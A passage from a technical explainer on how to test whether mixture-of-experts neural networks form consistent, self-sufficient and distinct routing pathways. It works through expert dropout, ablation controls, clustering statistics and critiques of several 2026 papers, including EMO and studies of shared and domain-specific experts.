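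An average over 82 tasks can also hide complete failures. If about 12 of the tasks fell to chance and the other 70 were unaffected, average accuracy would drop from 85.8% to roughly 74%. "Largely intact" would then be true of the model but false of those 12 tasks, so a researcher should report the loss for each task. (A separate experiment, in which Cook and colleagues disabled the largest experts, did hurt the difficult tasks most.)

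The collapse without dropout is surprising because the blocked experts hold less than 5% of each layer's total weight, as at most two experts per layer can be below 0.025. Some of them may have large outputs, which could explain the collapse. The routing penalty may even encourage this, because it depends on an expert's weight but not on the size of its output. A large expert with a weight of 0.50 and an output of 2 contributes 1.0 to the layer and adds 0.50 × 32² = 512 to LPC. With a weight of 0.02 and an output of 50, it still contributes 1.0 but adds only about 20. The model could therefore lower its penalty without relying on the expert any less. Recording the size of each expert's output would show whether this happened.

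### How expert dropout works

Ordinary dropout switches off neurons at random during training. Expert dropout switches off whole experts, and an expert's chance of removal rises as its routing weight falls. With a maximum of 80%, an expert with a weight of 0.05 has a 40% chance of removal. The simplest rule that gives these values is linear:

chance of removal = p_max × max(0, 1 − w / 0.1)

Here w is an expert's routing weight and p_max is the maximum probability of removing an expert. With p_max = 0.8, an expert with w = 0.05 has a removal probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The probability is 0.72 when w = 0.01 and zero when w is 0.1 or more.

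Under this rule, an expert with a weight of 0.02 is missing 64% of the time. If that expert does something important, the model makes errors whenever it is missing, so training shifts the work to experts that are reliably present. Because this penalizes combining a small weight with a large output, the routing weights become a better guide to which experts the model needs.

One objection is that this training already exposes the model to the test condition, in which low-weight experts are removed. Under the linear rule, every expert below the test threshold of 0.025 has a 60% to 80% chance of removal during training. If six of the nine experts had weights near zero and the draws were independent, all six would be missing together, as in the test, in about 26% of training draws (0.8⁶).

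One reply is that robustness was the aim, since Cook and colleagues wanted to know what makes pathways self-sufficient and treat dropout as a counterpart of the noisy signals in a brain. The criterion concerns what a trained network can do, and a network that learned to work without certain experts can work without them. This seems right, although the model without dropout failed, which suggests that unequal experts don't become self-sufficient on their own.

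A narrower version of the objection remains, which is that the model may tolerate only the kind of removal used in training. A researcher can check this by changing the intervention, for instance by replacing a blocked expert's output with its output from another task instead of silencing it. Dropout might also have made the model robust to missing experts in general, in which case the pathway would not be special. Comparing the pathway with other sets of experts of the same size would show whether this is the case.

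### Choices that change the result

Routing weights are easy to record, but the size of an expert's contribution (its weight times its output) is a better basis for deciding which experts to remove. Removing each expert separately and measuring the loss in accuracy is better still, but it takes nine tests per task in the small models and thousands in a language model, and it misses experts that can replace each other. If the test fails when experts are removed by weight but succeeds when they are removed by contribution, the model does have a self-sufficient pathway, but the routing weights identify it poorly.

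After removing an expert, the researcher can leave the remaining weights alone or rescale them to add up to 1. If the weights are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, removing the last expert and rescaling barely changes the others, to 0.61 and 0.39. If the removed experts held half of the weight, rescaling would double the contribution of the others. In a language model that uses only the eight highest-weighted experts for each word, the researcher can also let the router replace a removed expert with the ninth-ranked one. This is a milder intervention than leaving the place empty, because the layer still runs eight experts.

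Blocking an expert usually means replacing its output with zero, which removes both the information it carries and any constant amount it adds regardless of the input. Suppose an expert always contributes about 1.0 to the layer's output and the others contribute 0.98. The next layer was trained on values near 1.98 and now receives 0.98, so it may fail even though no information is missing. Replacing the expert's output with its average over many trials keeps only the constant part. If accuracy recovers, the task needed that constant but not the rest of the expert's computation.

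Removing parts of a network can make the remaining parts perform badly just because their inputs are now unlike those in training. A pathway that does badly without the other experts may therefore depend on them, or it may only be disrupted by unfamiliar inputs. Training the remaining experts briefly can help to distinguish these explanations, because in the second case the pathway should recover quickly. But this training can also teach the experts something new, so the researcher should give the same training to a random set of experts and see whether it recovers equally well.

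Random sets of equal size are a useful control even without further training. If a pathway contains five of the nine experts in a small model, there are 126 ways to choose five, and 108 of these leave at least one expert in every layer. A researcher can test them all and see where the pathway ranks. If most of the sets do about as well, the model has plenty of spare capacity and the pathway is not a distinct part of it. Another good control is to keep only the experts for one task and test the model on a different task. Success on both tasks would suggest that the set is a smaller general-purpose model.

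### Sufficiency and necessity

Keeping only the pathway tests whether it is sufficient for the task, which is Cook and colleagues' criterion. The ablations in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* instead remove only the module being tested, which shows whether it is necessary. A drop in performance after that removal doesn't show that the module could do the task by itself.

The two tests together give four possible outcomes:

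| Only the pathway kept | Only the pathway removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | Task fails | The pathway does the work, and no other experts can replace it |
| Task succeeds | Task succeeds | The pathway can do the work, but so can the rest of the model |
| Task fails | Task fails | The work is spread over experts inside and outside the pathway |
| Task fails | Task succeeds | The researcher has picked the wrong experts |

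Whether to test for sufficiency or necessity depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a smaller model for one subject needs a set of experts that is sufficient for it, but removing an ability from a model requires finding a set that is necessary, because otherwise the remaining experts could still provide that ability.

### A language model trained to have usable subsets

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) applies the idea of self-sufficiency to a language model with 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts and activates eight per token. One expert is shared and always active, and the router chooses among the other 127. The researchers trained the model on 1 trillion tokens of text, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the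 same architecture and data.

The standard model and EMO differ only in their training objective. In the standard model, each token can use any experts, whereas in EMO all tokens in a document have to choose from the same pool. EMO averages the routing weights over the document and puts the highest-ranked experts into the pool. It then sets the weights of the other experts to zero and rescales the remaining weights.

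Suppose a layer has four experts and a document has two tokens. The first token's weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are 0.30, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25, so a pool of the two experts with the highest averages contains experts 1 and 2. The second token loses expert 4, which had tied with expert 2 for its highest weight, and its rescaled weights are 0.2 for expert 1 and 0.8 for expert 2.

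The pool excludes experts throughout training, so it acts much like expert dropout. The documents have no subject labels, but those on similar subjects should come to share experts. This assumes that each document mostly keeps to one subject.

Two details of the training mattered. Mixture-of-experts models usually have a penalty for uneven use of experts. Computing this penalty over only a few documents at a time spreads each document's tokens over many experts, whereas the pool restricts them to a limited set. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore computed it over many documents at once. They also chose each document's pool size at random, between 8 and 127 experts.

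To find the experts for a subject, the researchers ran the model on sample questions, averaged the routing weights and kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer. They used 40% of the questions in each subject area to select experts and the other 60% to test the result. Even one sample prompt was enough, though by default each prompt also contained several worked examples, so it held more text than a single question. EMO's scores depend little on how many experts remain, until very few are left:

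| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. With only a quarter of its experts, EMO scores about 1 point lower on the two multiple-choice tests, and with an eighth it scores 2 to 3 points lower. The standard model loses about 10 and 15 points. Guessing among MMLU's four answers gives 25%, so losses of 10 and 15 points would leave the standard model with about 43% and 14% of its score above chance. EMO retains 92% and 84%. The GSM8K scores are so low to begin with that one-point differences between them are probably noise.

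The controls support this result. The performance of random sets of experts fell quickly to chance as the sets got smaller, so general robustness to missing experts doesn't explain EMO's result. The standard model still did badly when the researchers selected its experts with Easy-EP, a method that takes more computation, and its drop in performance persisted after further training on the task. Poor selection and unfamiliar inputs are therefore unlikely to explain most of its failure.

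There are limits to how independent the subsets are. They keep the router and the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and the shared expert stays active too. The shared expert doesn't seem to be what makes them work, however. In shorter training runs with a fixed pool size of 32, a version without a shared expert scored 37.2 on MMLU with 32 experts, and a version with one scored 36.6. (How to count experts that serve every subject is a matter for the distinctness test.)

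The same runs show how much the result depends on what the model was trained to do. The version with the shared expert and the fixed pool scored 36.6 with 32 experts but only 33.6 with all 128. Drawing the pool size at random during training removed this drop. The objection about rehearsal therefore applies to EMO as well, although the test differs from training in using one set of experts for a whole subject area rather than a pool fitted to one document.

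A further experiment suggests that a model can acquire much of this property late in training. The researchers took a standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens and introduced the document pools only in the final 50 billion. With 32 experts, it lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the standard model.

Making pathways self-sufficient reduces performance less in EMO than in Cook and colleagues' model. With all experts in place, EMO scores slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) but slightly lower on the other four measures: 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro, 12.0 against 13.9 on GSM8K, 63.1 against 63.9 on a set of nine multiple-choice tests, and 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers.

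The MMLU averages also leave out the category "other", a mixture of subjects that fit nowhere else. In the shorter runs, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as a sign that abilities are localised, since a mixed set of questions should need experts from many groups. Their explanation is plausible, but leaving out the category also means that the average losses apply only to questions with a clear subject.

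### What the experts in EMO specialise in

To see why the standard model fails, the researchers sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing weights. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Almost any text contains all of these, so a single document needs experts from many clusters, and no small set of experts is enough to handle text on one subject.

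In EMO, the clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and music. Tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same cluster, which is unsurprising because the document pool forces them to share experts. But the pool does not force two documents about health to use the same experts, and it is this sharing across documents that makes subsets for a subject possible. An AI tool, Claude Code, wrote the cluster descriptions, so the labels are weaker evidence than the measurements.

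A comparison of human-labelled subject areas supports the same conclusion. The researchers averaged the routing weights over the documents in each of 24 areas and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights have identical proportions. For most pairs of areas, the similarity was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. The early layers of both models distinguish subjects much less.

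Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in an application for children. This would require those experts to be necessary for producing such content, but the main experiments show only that chosen subsets are sufficient without the other experts. To test necessity, a developer would have to remove the gambling experts, keep all the others and check that the model can no longer produce gambling content.

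The paper reports one run each of EMO and the standard model on a trillion tokens. Its three random seeds vary only the examples used to select experts for GSM8K. A shorter EMO run on 130 billion tokens was also robust, losing 1.1 points on MMLU with 32 experts and 1.7 with 16, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of a single run. These experiments don't show whether another run would group the same subjects together, which is a question of consistency.

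### Several routes to the same output

When a pathway passes the test, other pathways that the router does not use may also work. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models that combine the parameters of several specialised models without retraining. Merging often changes which experts the router selects. Across six combinations of model and merging method, between 26.5% and 54.3% of the selections differed from those of the specialised model. Engineers tend to interpret such changes as damage.

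The researchers computed the output of a layer in the merged model twice from the same input, once with the experts that the merged model selects and once with those that the specialised model had selected. They did not change the experts themselves. The two outputs pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.896 and 0.976. The experts that had replaced each other were not duplicates, since even the most similar pairs had an average similarity below 0.1. The resemblance arises only when the layer combines several experts.

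The outputs are similar partly because the two selections overlap. If the shared experts contribute 10 in one direction, and the experts that differ add 2 to each output in unrelated directions, the similarity is 100 / 104 = 0.96. To account for this, the researchers tried random selections with the same overlap and the same weights. These scored 0.112 to 0.147 lower on average, but still roughly 0.75 or higher. Overlap therefore explains much of the similarity, but the specialised model's selection preserves the output better than random selections do.

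Cosine similarity ignores the size of the outputs, and small differences can add up over many layers, so Wang, Gu and colleagues also measured accuracy. Restoring the specialised model's routes changed accuracy on science questions by between −1.56 and +1.17 points, with no reliable gain in any of the six cases. Each case had only 64 or 256 questions, so these tests could easily miss an effect of a point or two.

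The tests could detect larger effects. When the researchers scrambled the routing in four layers of OLMoE, restoring the original routes recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points of accuracy. With all 16 layers scrambled, it recovered 26.6 to 32.8 points. Scrambling a single layer did not consistently lower accuracy. So routing matters, but a model can tolerate a fair amount of change in which experts it uses.

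A pathway that passes the self-sufficiency test may not be the only one that would work. Suppose any two of three experts can do a task. Three pairs are then sufficient, and the router's preference for one pair doesn't show that the other two would fail. Removing any one expert leaves a pair that works, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that the task needs none of them, even though removing any two makes it fail. To look for alternatives, the researcher can exclude one or more experts of the known pathway, search the remaining experts for another set that performs the task, and repeat with different exclusions.

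## Testing how many different pathways there are

A single pathway that serves every task can be both consistent and self-sufficient. To establish distinctness, a researcher has to show that the network has several pathways and that similar tasks share them.

### Grouping tasks by their routes

Cook and colleagues use k-means clustering to sort the 82 tasks into ten clusters, based on each task's 27 average routing weights, one per expert in each of the three phases of a trial. They then compare the cluster sizes in the baseline and Mixture-of-Pathways models.

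K-means starts with ten centres and assigns each task to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its tasks and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

In the Mixture-of-Pathways model, a few clusters contain more than 20 tasks each and many contain only a handful. Each model's 82 tasks are divided into ten clusters, so at most three can be that large. The baseline's clusters are more even in size, and its largest cluster is significantly smaller (p = 0.014 in the preprint). Cook and colleagues conclude that the baseline's routing is much less distinct.

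There is some logic to this, because k-means tends to split a single shapeless cloud of tasks into clusters of similar size. But ten real groups of about eight tasks each would also produce clusters of similar size.

Uneven clusters can also arise when the tasks don't form groups. If the tasks lie on a continuum from mostly using skip connections to mostly using small experts, and most are near the skip end, k-means will cut the continuum into ten pieces, and those near the skip end will contain the most tasks. This is quite plausible because the routing cost pushes every task toward the skip connections as far as the task's difficulty allows.

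### Why ten clusters are not ten pathways

K-means always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, so the number ten says nothing about the model. The sizes don't count pathways either. Consider two invented models:

- The uneven model has clusters of 30, 22, 12, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 tasks.
- The even model has two clusters of 9 tasks and eight of 8.

A common way to summarise such sizes is the effective number of clusters, which is the exponential of the entropy:

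effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of tasks in cluster i. Ten equal clusters give an effective number of 10, and the number falls as tasks concentrate in fewer clusters. It is about 5.5 for the uneven model and about 10 for the even model. Cook and colleagues count the uneven pattern in favour of their model, but by this measure it corresponds to fewer pathways.

This measure ignores how far apart the clusters are, however. Ten clusters with nearly identical routes should count as about one pathway. A variant of the formula allows for this by replacing pᵢ inside the logarithm with Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the similarity of clusters i and j, from 0 to 1. The overlap between two clusters' average routing weights would serve as the similarity. If all pairs of clusters are equally similar, the results are:

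| | Sizes only | Similarity 0.1 | Similarity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Even model | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

If the uneven model's clusters are far apart and the even model's are nearly identical, the uneven model has more pathways after all, 3.5 compared with 1.0. This may well be true of the two real models, but we can't tell from the cluster sizes.

The criterion requires several tasks to reuse a pathway, so a cluster with only one task cannot meet it. In the uneven model, only seven of the ten clusters could qualify.

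### Evidence from the routing plots

The plots of routing weights support Cook and colleagues' claim better than the cluster sizes do. In the Mixture-of-Pathways model, nearly all tasks rely on the skip connections before the stimulus appears, and most still do while it is present. During the response, different clusters use different combinations of experts. The baseline's clusters use much the same combinations throughout.

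The plots also suggest that the range of pathways is narrow. Even in the cluster that relies most on the large experts, those experts' average weight is only 0.11, so the clusters differ mainly in which layers use the small expert. If the large expert never has the highest weight in a layer, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of leading experts are possible in any phase. But averaging over phases hides some variety. In one trial of a more complicated task, the model switches between pathways several times.

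When Cook and colleagues disabled the large expert in every layer, the Mixture-of-Pathways model still did the simplest tasks accurately but did much worse on difficult ones. The baseline fell to near chance on all tasks. The Mixture-of-Pathways model therefore has at least two groups of tasks that depend on different experts. This conclusion doesn't depend on any choice of clusters, but it falls far short of showing that there are ten such groups.

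### Better ways to count

A researcher can choose the number of clusters by trying every number from 2 to, say, 20 and seeing which separates the tasks best. The silhouette score measures this separation. For each task, let a be its average distance to the other tasks in its cluster and b its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster. The task's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A task with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, while one with a = 0.45 and b = 0.5 scores 0.1 and could almost as well belong to the other cluster. The average score over all tasks shows how clearly the clusters separate.

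The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't show that a model has only one pathway. To test for that, the researcher needs artificial tasks whose weights are drawn from a single elongated cluster with the same averages and correlations as the real weights. If k-means separates the artificial tasks as well as the real ones, there is no evidence of more than one cluster.

Clusters should also be stable. A simple check is to cluster the tasks once using odd-numbered trials and once using even-numbered trials, then count how many pairs of tasks are together in both clusterings or apart in both, correcting for chance. Real groups should appear both times, but if the tasks lie on a continuum, the boundaries between clusters are arbitrary and will tend to move.

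Another approach uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing either the task or its route helps predict the other. It is the entropy of the routes minus their average entropy within each kind of task. Suppose there are two routes and two equally common kinds of task. If 90% of the delay tasks take route A and 90% of the other tasks take route B, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. If both kinds of task used the two routes equally, it would be zero.

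Mutual information is easy to overestimate when there are many possible routes. For example, a researcher might run 82 tasks with 50 trials each and record the routes so finely that every trial has its own. The mutual information is then 6.36 bits, the highest possible value for 82 tasks, even if the routes are random. Shuffling the task labels reveals the problem, because the shuffled data also give 6.36 bits. The researcher should either subtract the shuffled value from the result or merge similar routes before calculating it.

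Another shuffle tests whether the model coordinates its routing across layers, since a pathway is a combination of experts from different layers. Shuffling each layer's weights among the tasks independently preserves the routing within each layer but breaks these combinations. If the clusters remain equally clear, each layer may have distinct routes, but there is little evidence that the model coordinates them.

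The criterion also requires the tasks in each cluster to be similar. Cook and colleagues report no statistical test of this. Such a test is fairly easy with Mod-Cog, because many of its tasks belong to families of variants on the same original task. The researcher can count how often two tasks from the same family share a cluster, then compare this with the count after shuffling the family labels. The comparison is needed because large clusters produce many matches by chance. Two randomly chosen tasks share a cluster 23% of the time in the uneven model above, but only 9% of the time in the even one.

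### Counting routes layer by layer

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 24 layers of 16 experts each. Even if we count only the highest-weighted expert in each layer, such a model has 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible paths. They compared a standard model, where every layer has its own router, with one where each block of four consecutive layers shares a router. Sharing should concentrate tokens on fewer paths, because neighbouring layers receive similar inputs and a shared router will often select corresponding experts in them.

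These are the results for 7.18 million tokens:

| | Separate routers | Shared routers |
|---|---|---|
| Different paths observed | 6.26 million | 5.11 million |
| Entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Effective number of paths | 4.82 million | 2.31 million |
| Reuse of experts between consecutive layers | about 48% | about 79% |

Paths repeat across tokens, which would almost never happen if each token took one of the 10²⁹ possible paths at random. This is more informative than the result Gu and colleagues emphasise, that tokens concentrate in a tiny fraction of the possible paths. That would be true of any model, since 7.18 million tokens can't take more than 7.18 million paths.

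The effective numbers also depend on the sample size. If every token had its own path, the entropy would be 22.78 bits, only slightly above the standard model's 22.20 bits. With more tokens, both effective numbers would probably rise. The comparison between the models is still useful, but neither number is a count of a model's pathways.

The counts are so high partly because paths have to match exactly. Two tokens count as taking different paths even if they use the same leading expert in 23 layers and a different one only in the last. Cook and colleagues' method has the opposite bias, because k-means with only ten clusters will put quite different routes in the same cluster.

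A further experiment suggests that a model can perform as well with far fewer paths. Gu and colleagues trained a model with shared routers for 5,000 steps, identified its most common paths, and then allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. But the restricted models could adapt to the limit during training, so this doesn't show that the unrestricted model uses only 500 paths.

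The reuse figures measure how steady a token's route is from layer to layer. Gu and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match each layer's experts to the next layer's, then measured how much a token's sets of experts in consecutive layers overlapped. Each set has four experts, so 48% corresponds to roughly 2.6 shared experts and 79% to 3.5. Routes are therefore much steadier when the layers share a router. But a model that sent every token through the same four matched experts would have 100% reuse and only one pathway, so high reuse is not evidence of distinctness.

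Some common paths specialised, mostly in types of word. Some handled punctuation, and others handled personal names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained". This happened in both models and was more pronounced with shared routers. These paths group similar tokens, which may or may not correspond to groups of similar tasks.

It is also unclear how much the experts on different paths differ in function. When Gu and colleagues randomly permuted the experts in every layer, perplexity rose by about 5,300% in the standard model but only 237% in the one with shared routers. They attribute the smaller rise to more distributed representations within each expert. It could also mean that the experts are more interchangeable, in which case some paths with different expert numbers would compute much the same thing.

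### Experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that language models mostly lack separate pathways for different subjects. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they averaged the routing weights at the last token of each question, then took the six or eight highest-ranked experts in each layer, matching the number the model normally activates.

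They measured the overlap between domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. For sets of eight, two domains would share about 7.4 experts on average. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share one on average, for a similarity of about 0.07.

Wang and colleagues then identified a "standing committee" in each layer. To be a candidate, an expert had to be among the highest-ranked in more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of the nine. A candidate joined the committee unless another candidate was at least as good in both average rank and steadiness, and better in at least one. In the layers highlighted in the main results, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the total routing weight.

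The committees are small partly because of this rule. In the first layer of OLMoE, one expert ranks first in every domain. No other expert can match its average rank or be steadier, so the committee has one member, however many other experts serve all nine domains. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts rank highest in every domain but only four are on the committee, so the common core can be larger than the committee.

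Committee membership also depends on how many experts the model activates. OLMoE normally uses eight per token. When Wang and colleagues reduced this to six, only 39% of the original members remained. With four experts, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

The study also reports a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3. Most of this inequality, and most of its increase with the size of the expert pool, follows from activating only a few experts, though Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that a few experts dominate and that larger pools strengthen their dominance. A model that always divided its weight equally among the same eight of 64 experts would score 0.875. The value would be 0.906 for six of 64 experts and 0.938 for eight of 128.

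The use of the last token is a more serious concern. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:". At that point the model is about to produce a letter, so similar routing in law and chemistry may reflect the shared format. Experts that handle chemical terms would be active earlier in the question, where this measurement would miss them.

Wang and colleagues addressed part of this concern by repeating the analysis on web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but mostly with different members. Across the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, only 8 of the 32 members on MMLU are also members on web text, compared with about 1 expected by chance. In six of these layers, the two committees have no expert in common. This is some evidence of distinct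 pathways for different kinds of text, because the experts that serve all subdivisions of one kind mostly don't do so for the other.

The experts on these committees seem to matter. When the researchers blocked a single layer's committee and rescaled the remaining weights, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than 35%. Even among the questions the model answered, accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, so blocking the committee seems to disrupt the form of the answers and not just the knowledge behind them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts of similar weight.

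### Experts for one subject

Do, Le and Tran (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* They examined ten language models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and report that each had at least one expert specific to mathematics.

To find such experts, they first estimated how strongly each token in a question affects the model's loss and labelled the most influential 15% to 50% as "domain-specific". They then scored each expert:

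score = how often the expert is active in the domain × (share of its tokens that are domain-specific − share that are not)

An expert that is active on 40% of mathematics tokens, 60% of them domain-specific, scores 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08. An expert that is active on 5% of the tokens, 90% of them domain-specific, scores 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04. The first expert ranks higher even though the second is more selective.

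The score does not compare one domain with others. A token counts as domain-specific if it matters for the question, and a word such as "not" may matter in any subject. The same expert could therefore score highest in mathematics, law and biology, and a member of a standing committee could qualify as a domain-specific expert.

Do and colleagues tested the highest-scoring expert of each model by tripling its routing weight on a sample of 10% of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. All ten models improved, by between 3% and 45%. This shows that the original routing wasn't ideal for these questions. But the main results include no random expert for comparison, and they don't show whether the same change would help with law. If it did, the expert would be generally useful rather than specific to mathematics.

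When Do and colleagues multiplied the weights of 20 supposed biology experts in GPT-OSS-20B by 5, the model's accuracy on biology questions rose from 76.4% to 78.7%. But accuracy also rose, to 77.0%, when they multiplied those weights by 0.1, which should reduce the experts' contribution. If answering biology questions depended on these experts, accuracy should have fallen. Both increases are small and may be noise.

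### Overlapping experts and selective routes

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) measured how much experts differ in the inputs they receive. A layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. For each expert, the researchers collected the tokens the router sends it and found the 128 directions that best describe how those tokens vary.

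They then divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the typical distance between an expert's overall set and the sets for small neighbourhoods of its own tokens. This ratio would be well above 1 if experts handled clearly separate kinds of input. In three layers from each of six models, it ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. By this measure, two experts' sets differ about as much as one expert's overall set differs from the sets for its own neighbourhoods.

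Overlapping experts might still be poor substitutes for one another. To test this, Tian and colleagues measured how much of each token's representation the directions of its selected experts miss. They compared this with alternative sets of the same size, whose experts handle similar numbers of tokens. The alternatives missed more in all 18 layers, with a median of 1.283 times as much.

Matching the alternatives by workload is a good precaution, because heavily used experts might otherwise fit most tokens better. But the result is weaker evidence of specialisation than it may seem, because any router that sends similar inputs to the same expert will tend to produce the same result. A frozen router with random weights could too.

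Similar inputs also don't make experts redundant. In 39 comparisons across three models, Tian and colleagues added the selected experts one after another and measured how well the model predicted the next token. The additional expert improved prediction in 24 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Two experts can do different things with similar inputs, so overlapping inputs don't rule out distinctness.

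### How the same weights can give opposite results

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. An invented layer with 12 experts illustrates this. Experts A and B serve all ten subjects, and each of the other ten experts favours one subject. The average weights for any subject are:

| Expert | Weight |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 |
| The subject's own expert | 0.15 |
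| Each of the other nine experts | 0.033 |

If a researcher compares the top two experts in each subject, they are always A and B, so the Jaccard similarity is 1 and the layer seems to have a single pathway. With the top three, two subjects share A and B but differ in the third expert, so the similarity falls to 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the researcher instead looks for experts with at least twice as much weight in one subject as in any other, A and B are excluded, each subject has one expert of its own, and the similarity is 0.

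All three results are correct. The similarity of 0.87 between domains in the standing-committee study leaves room for about one expert to differ. Wang and colleagues' own method relies on such differences. Before looking for a committee, they used silhouette scores to select domains whose routing vectors form clearly separate clusters. They calculated these scores from the weights of all experts and only later reduced the weights to sets of six or eight.

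Whether a model has distinct pathways also depends on whether the "tasks" being compared are kinds of word, subjects or languages, so a report of the result should specify which. Routes may divide by subject, as in EMO, or by type of word, as in the standard model trained for comparison with it. If they divide by type of word, averages over whole subjects will look alike even if the model routes individual tokens very selectively.

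Experts that serve every task need separate treatment. Including them makes all pathways look alike, while leaving them out can exaggerate differences that hardly affect the output. A researcher can report the common experts and their share of the weight, compare the remaining experts between tasks, and then use ablation to see whether the differences matter. Invented accuracies for two subjects show what distinct pathways would look like:

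| Experts kept | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Common experts only | 35% | 38% |
| Common and mathematics experts | 60% | 40% |
| Common and law experts | 37% | 62% |

Each subject needs its own experts here, and the other subject's experts can't replace them. If the experts common to both subjects scored 58% and 60% on their own, the model would have one pathway with a few minor additions, even if the routing weights clearly separated the two subjects.

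## Applying the criteria to networks that have no router

When a network has no router whose choices can be recorded, a researcher must find the part of the network that does the task before applying the three criteria. The result is usually a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The remaining weights form a subnetwork, which the researcher tests in place of a pathway.

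### Finding a mask

One way to find a mask is to learn it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this as follows:

1. Train the network on all its tasks, then freeze the weights.
2. Choose a target task, such as the addition problems in a network that both adds and multiplies.
3. Give each weight an adjustable number, called a logit, that sets the probability of keeping the weight. The logits start at about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9.
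4. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, apply it and measure the error on the target task.
5. Adjust the logits to reduce the error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the logits. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
6. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

The penalty pushes all the logits down equally, so a weight tends to stay in the mask only if the target task needs it. The masks have to be binary because if a mask could multiply a weight by 0.3, learning the mask would change the network's function instead of selecting part of it.

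Even a binary mask is trained, however, and large networks with random, untrained weights can contain subnetworks that do a task reasonably well. A good control is therefore to learn a mask for an untrained copy of the network. If that mask works equally well with as few weights, the performance comes from the search for the mask, and the result is little evidence of what the original network had learned. Another precaution is to train the mask to reproduce the original network's outputs, including its mistakes, instead of the correct answers. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) did this in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*.

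The other way to find a mask is to rank the weights by how much damage removing each one does. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) did this for a small network in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They set each of its 194,700 weights to zero in turn, measured the average squared change in the outputs for the target task, and restored the weight before testing the next. They then kept the top-ranked quarter of the weights in each layer and removed the rest together.

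Suppose four weights contribute 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 to an output of 2.6. Their scores are 4, 0.25, 0.01 and 0, so the mask keeps only the first weight and the output falls to 2.0. The mask's size depends mostly on the researcher's choice to keep a quarter of the weights, not on how many weights are necessary for the task. Shi and colleagues also exclude weights with scores near zero, so a mask can contain less than a quarter of the weights. As with experts, removing weights one at a time misses weights that can replace each other.

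### Restating the criteria for masks

To test self-sufficiency, the researcher applies the mask and measures accuracy on new examples of the target task. A learned mask will usually pass, because the search selected it for accuracy on that task. The result is informative only when considered together with the size of the mask and the accuracy of control masks.

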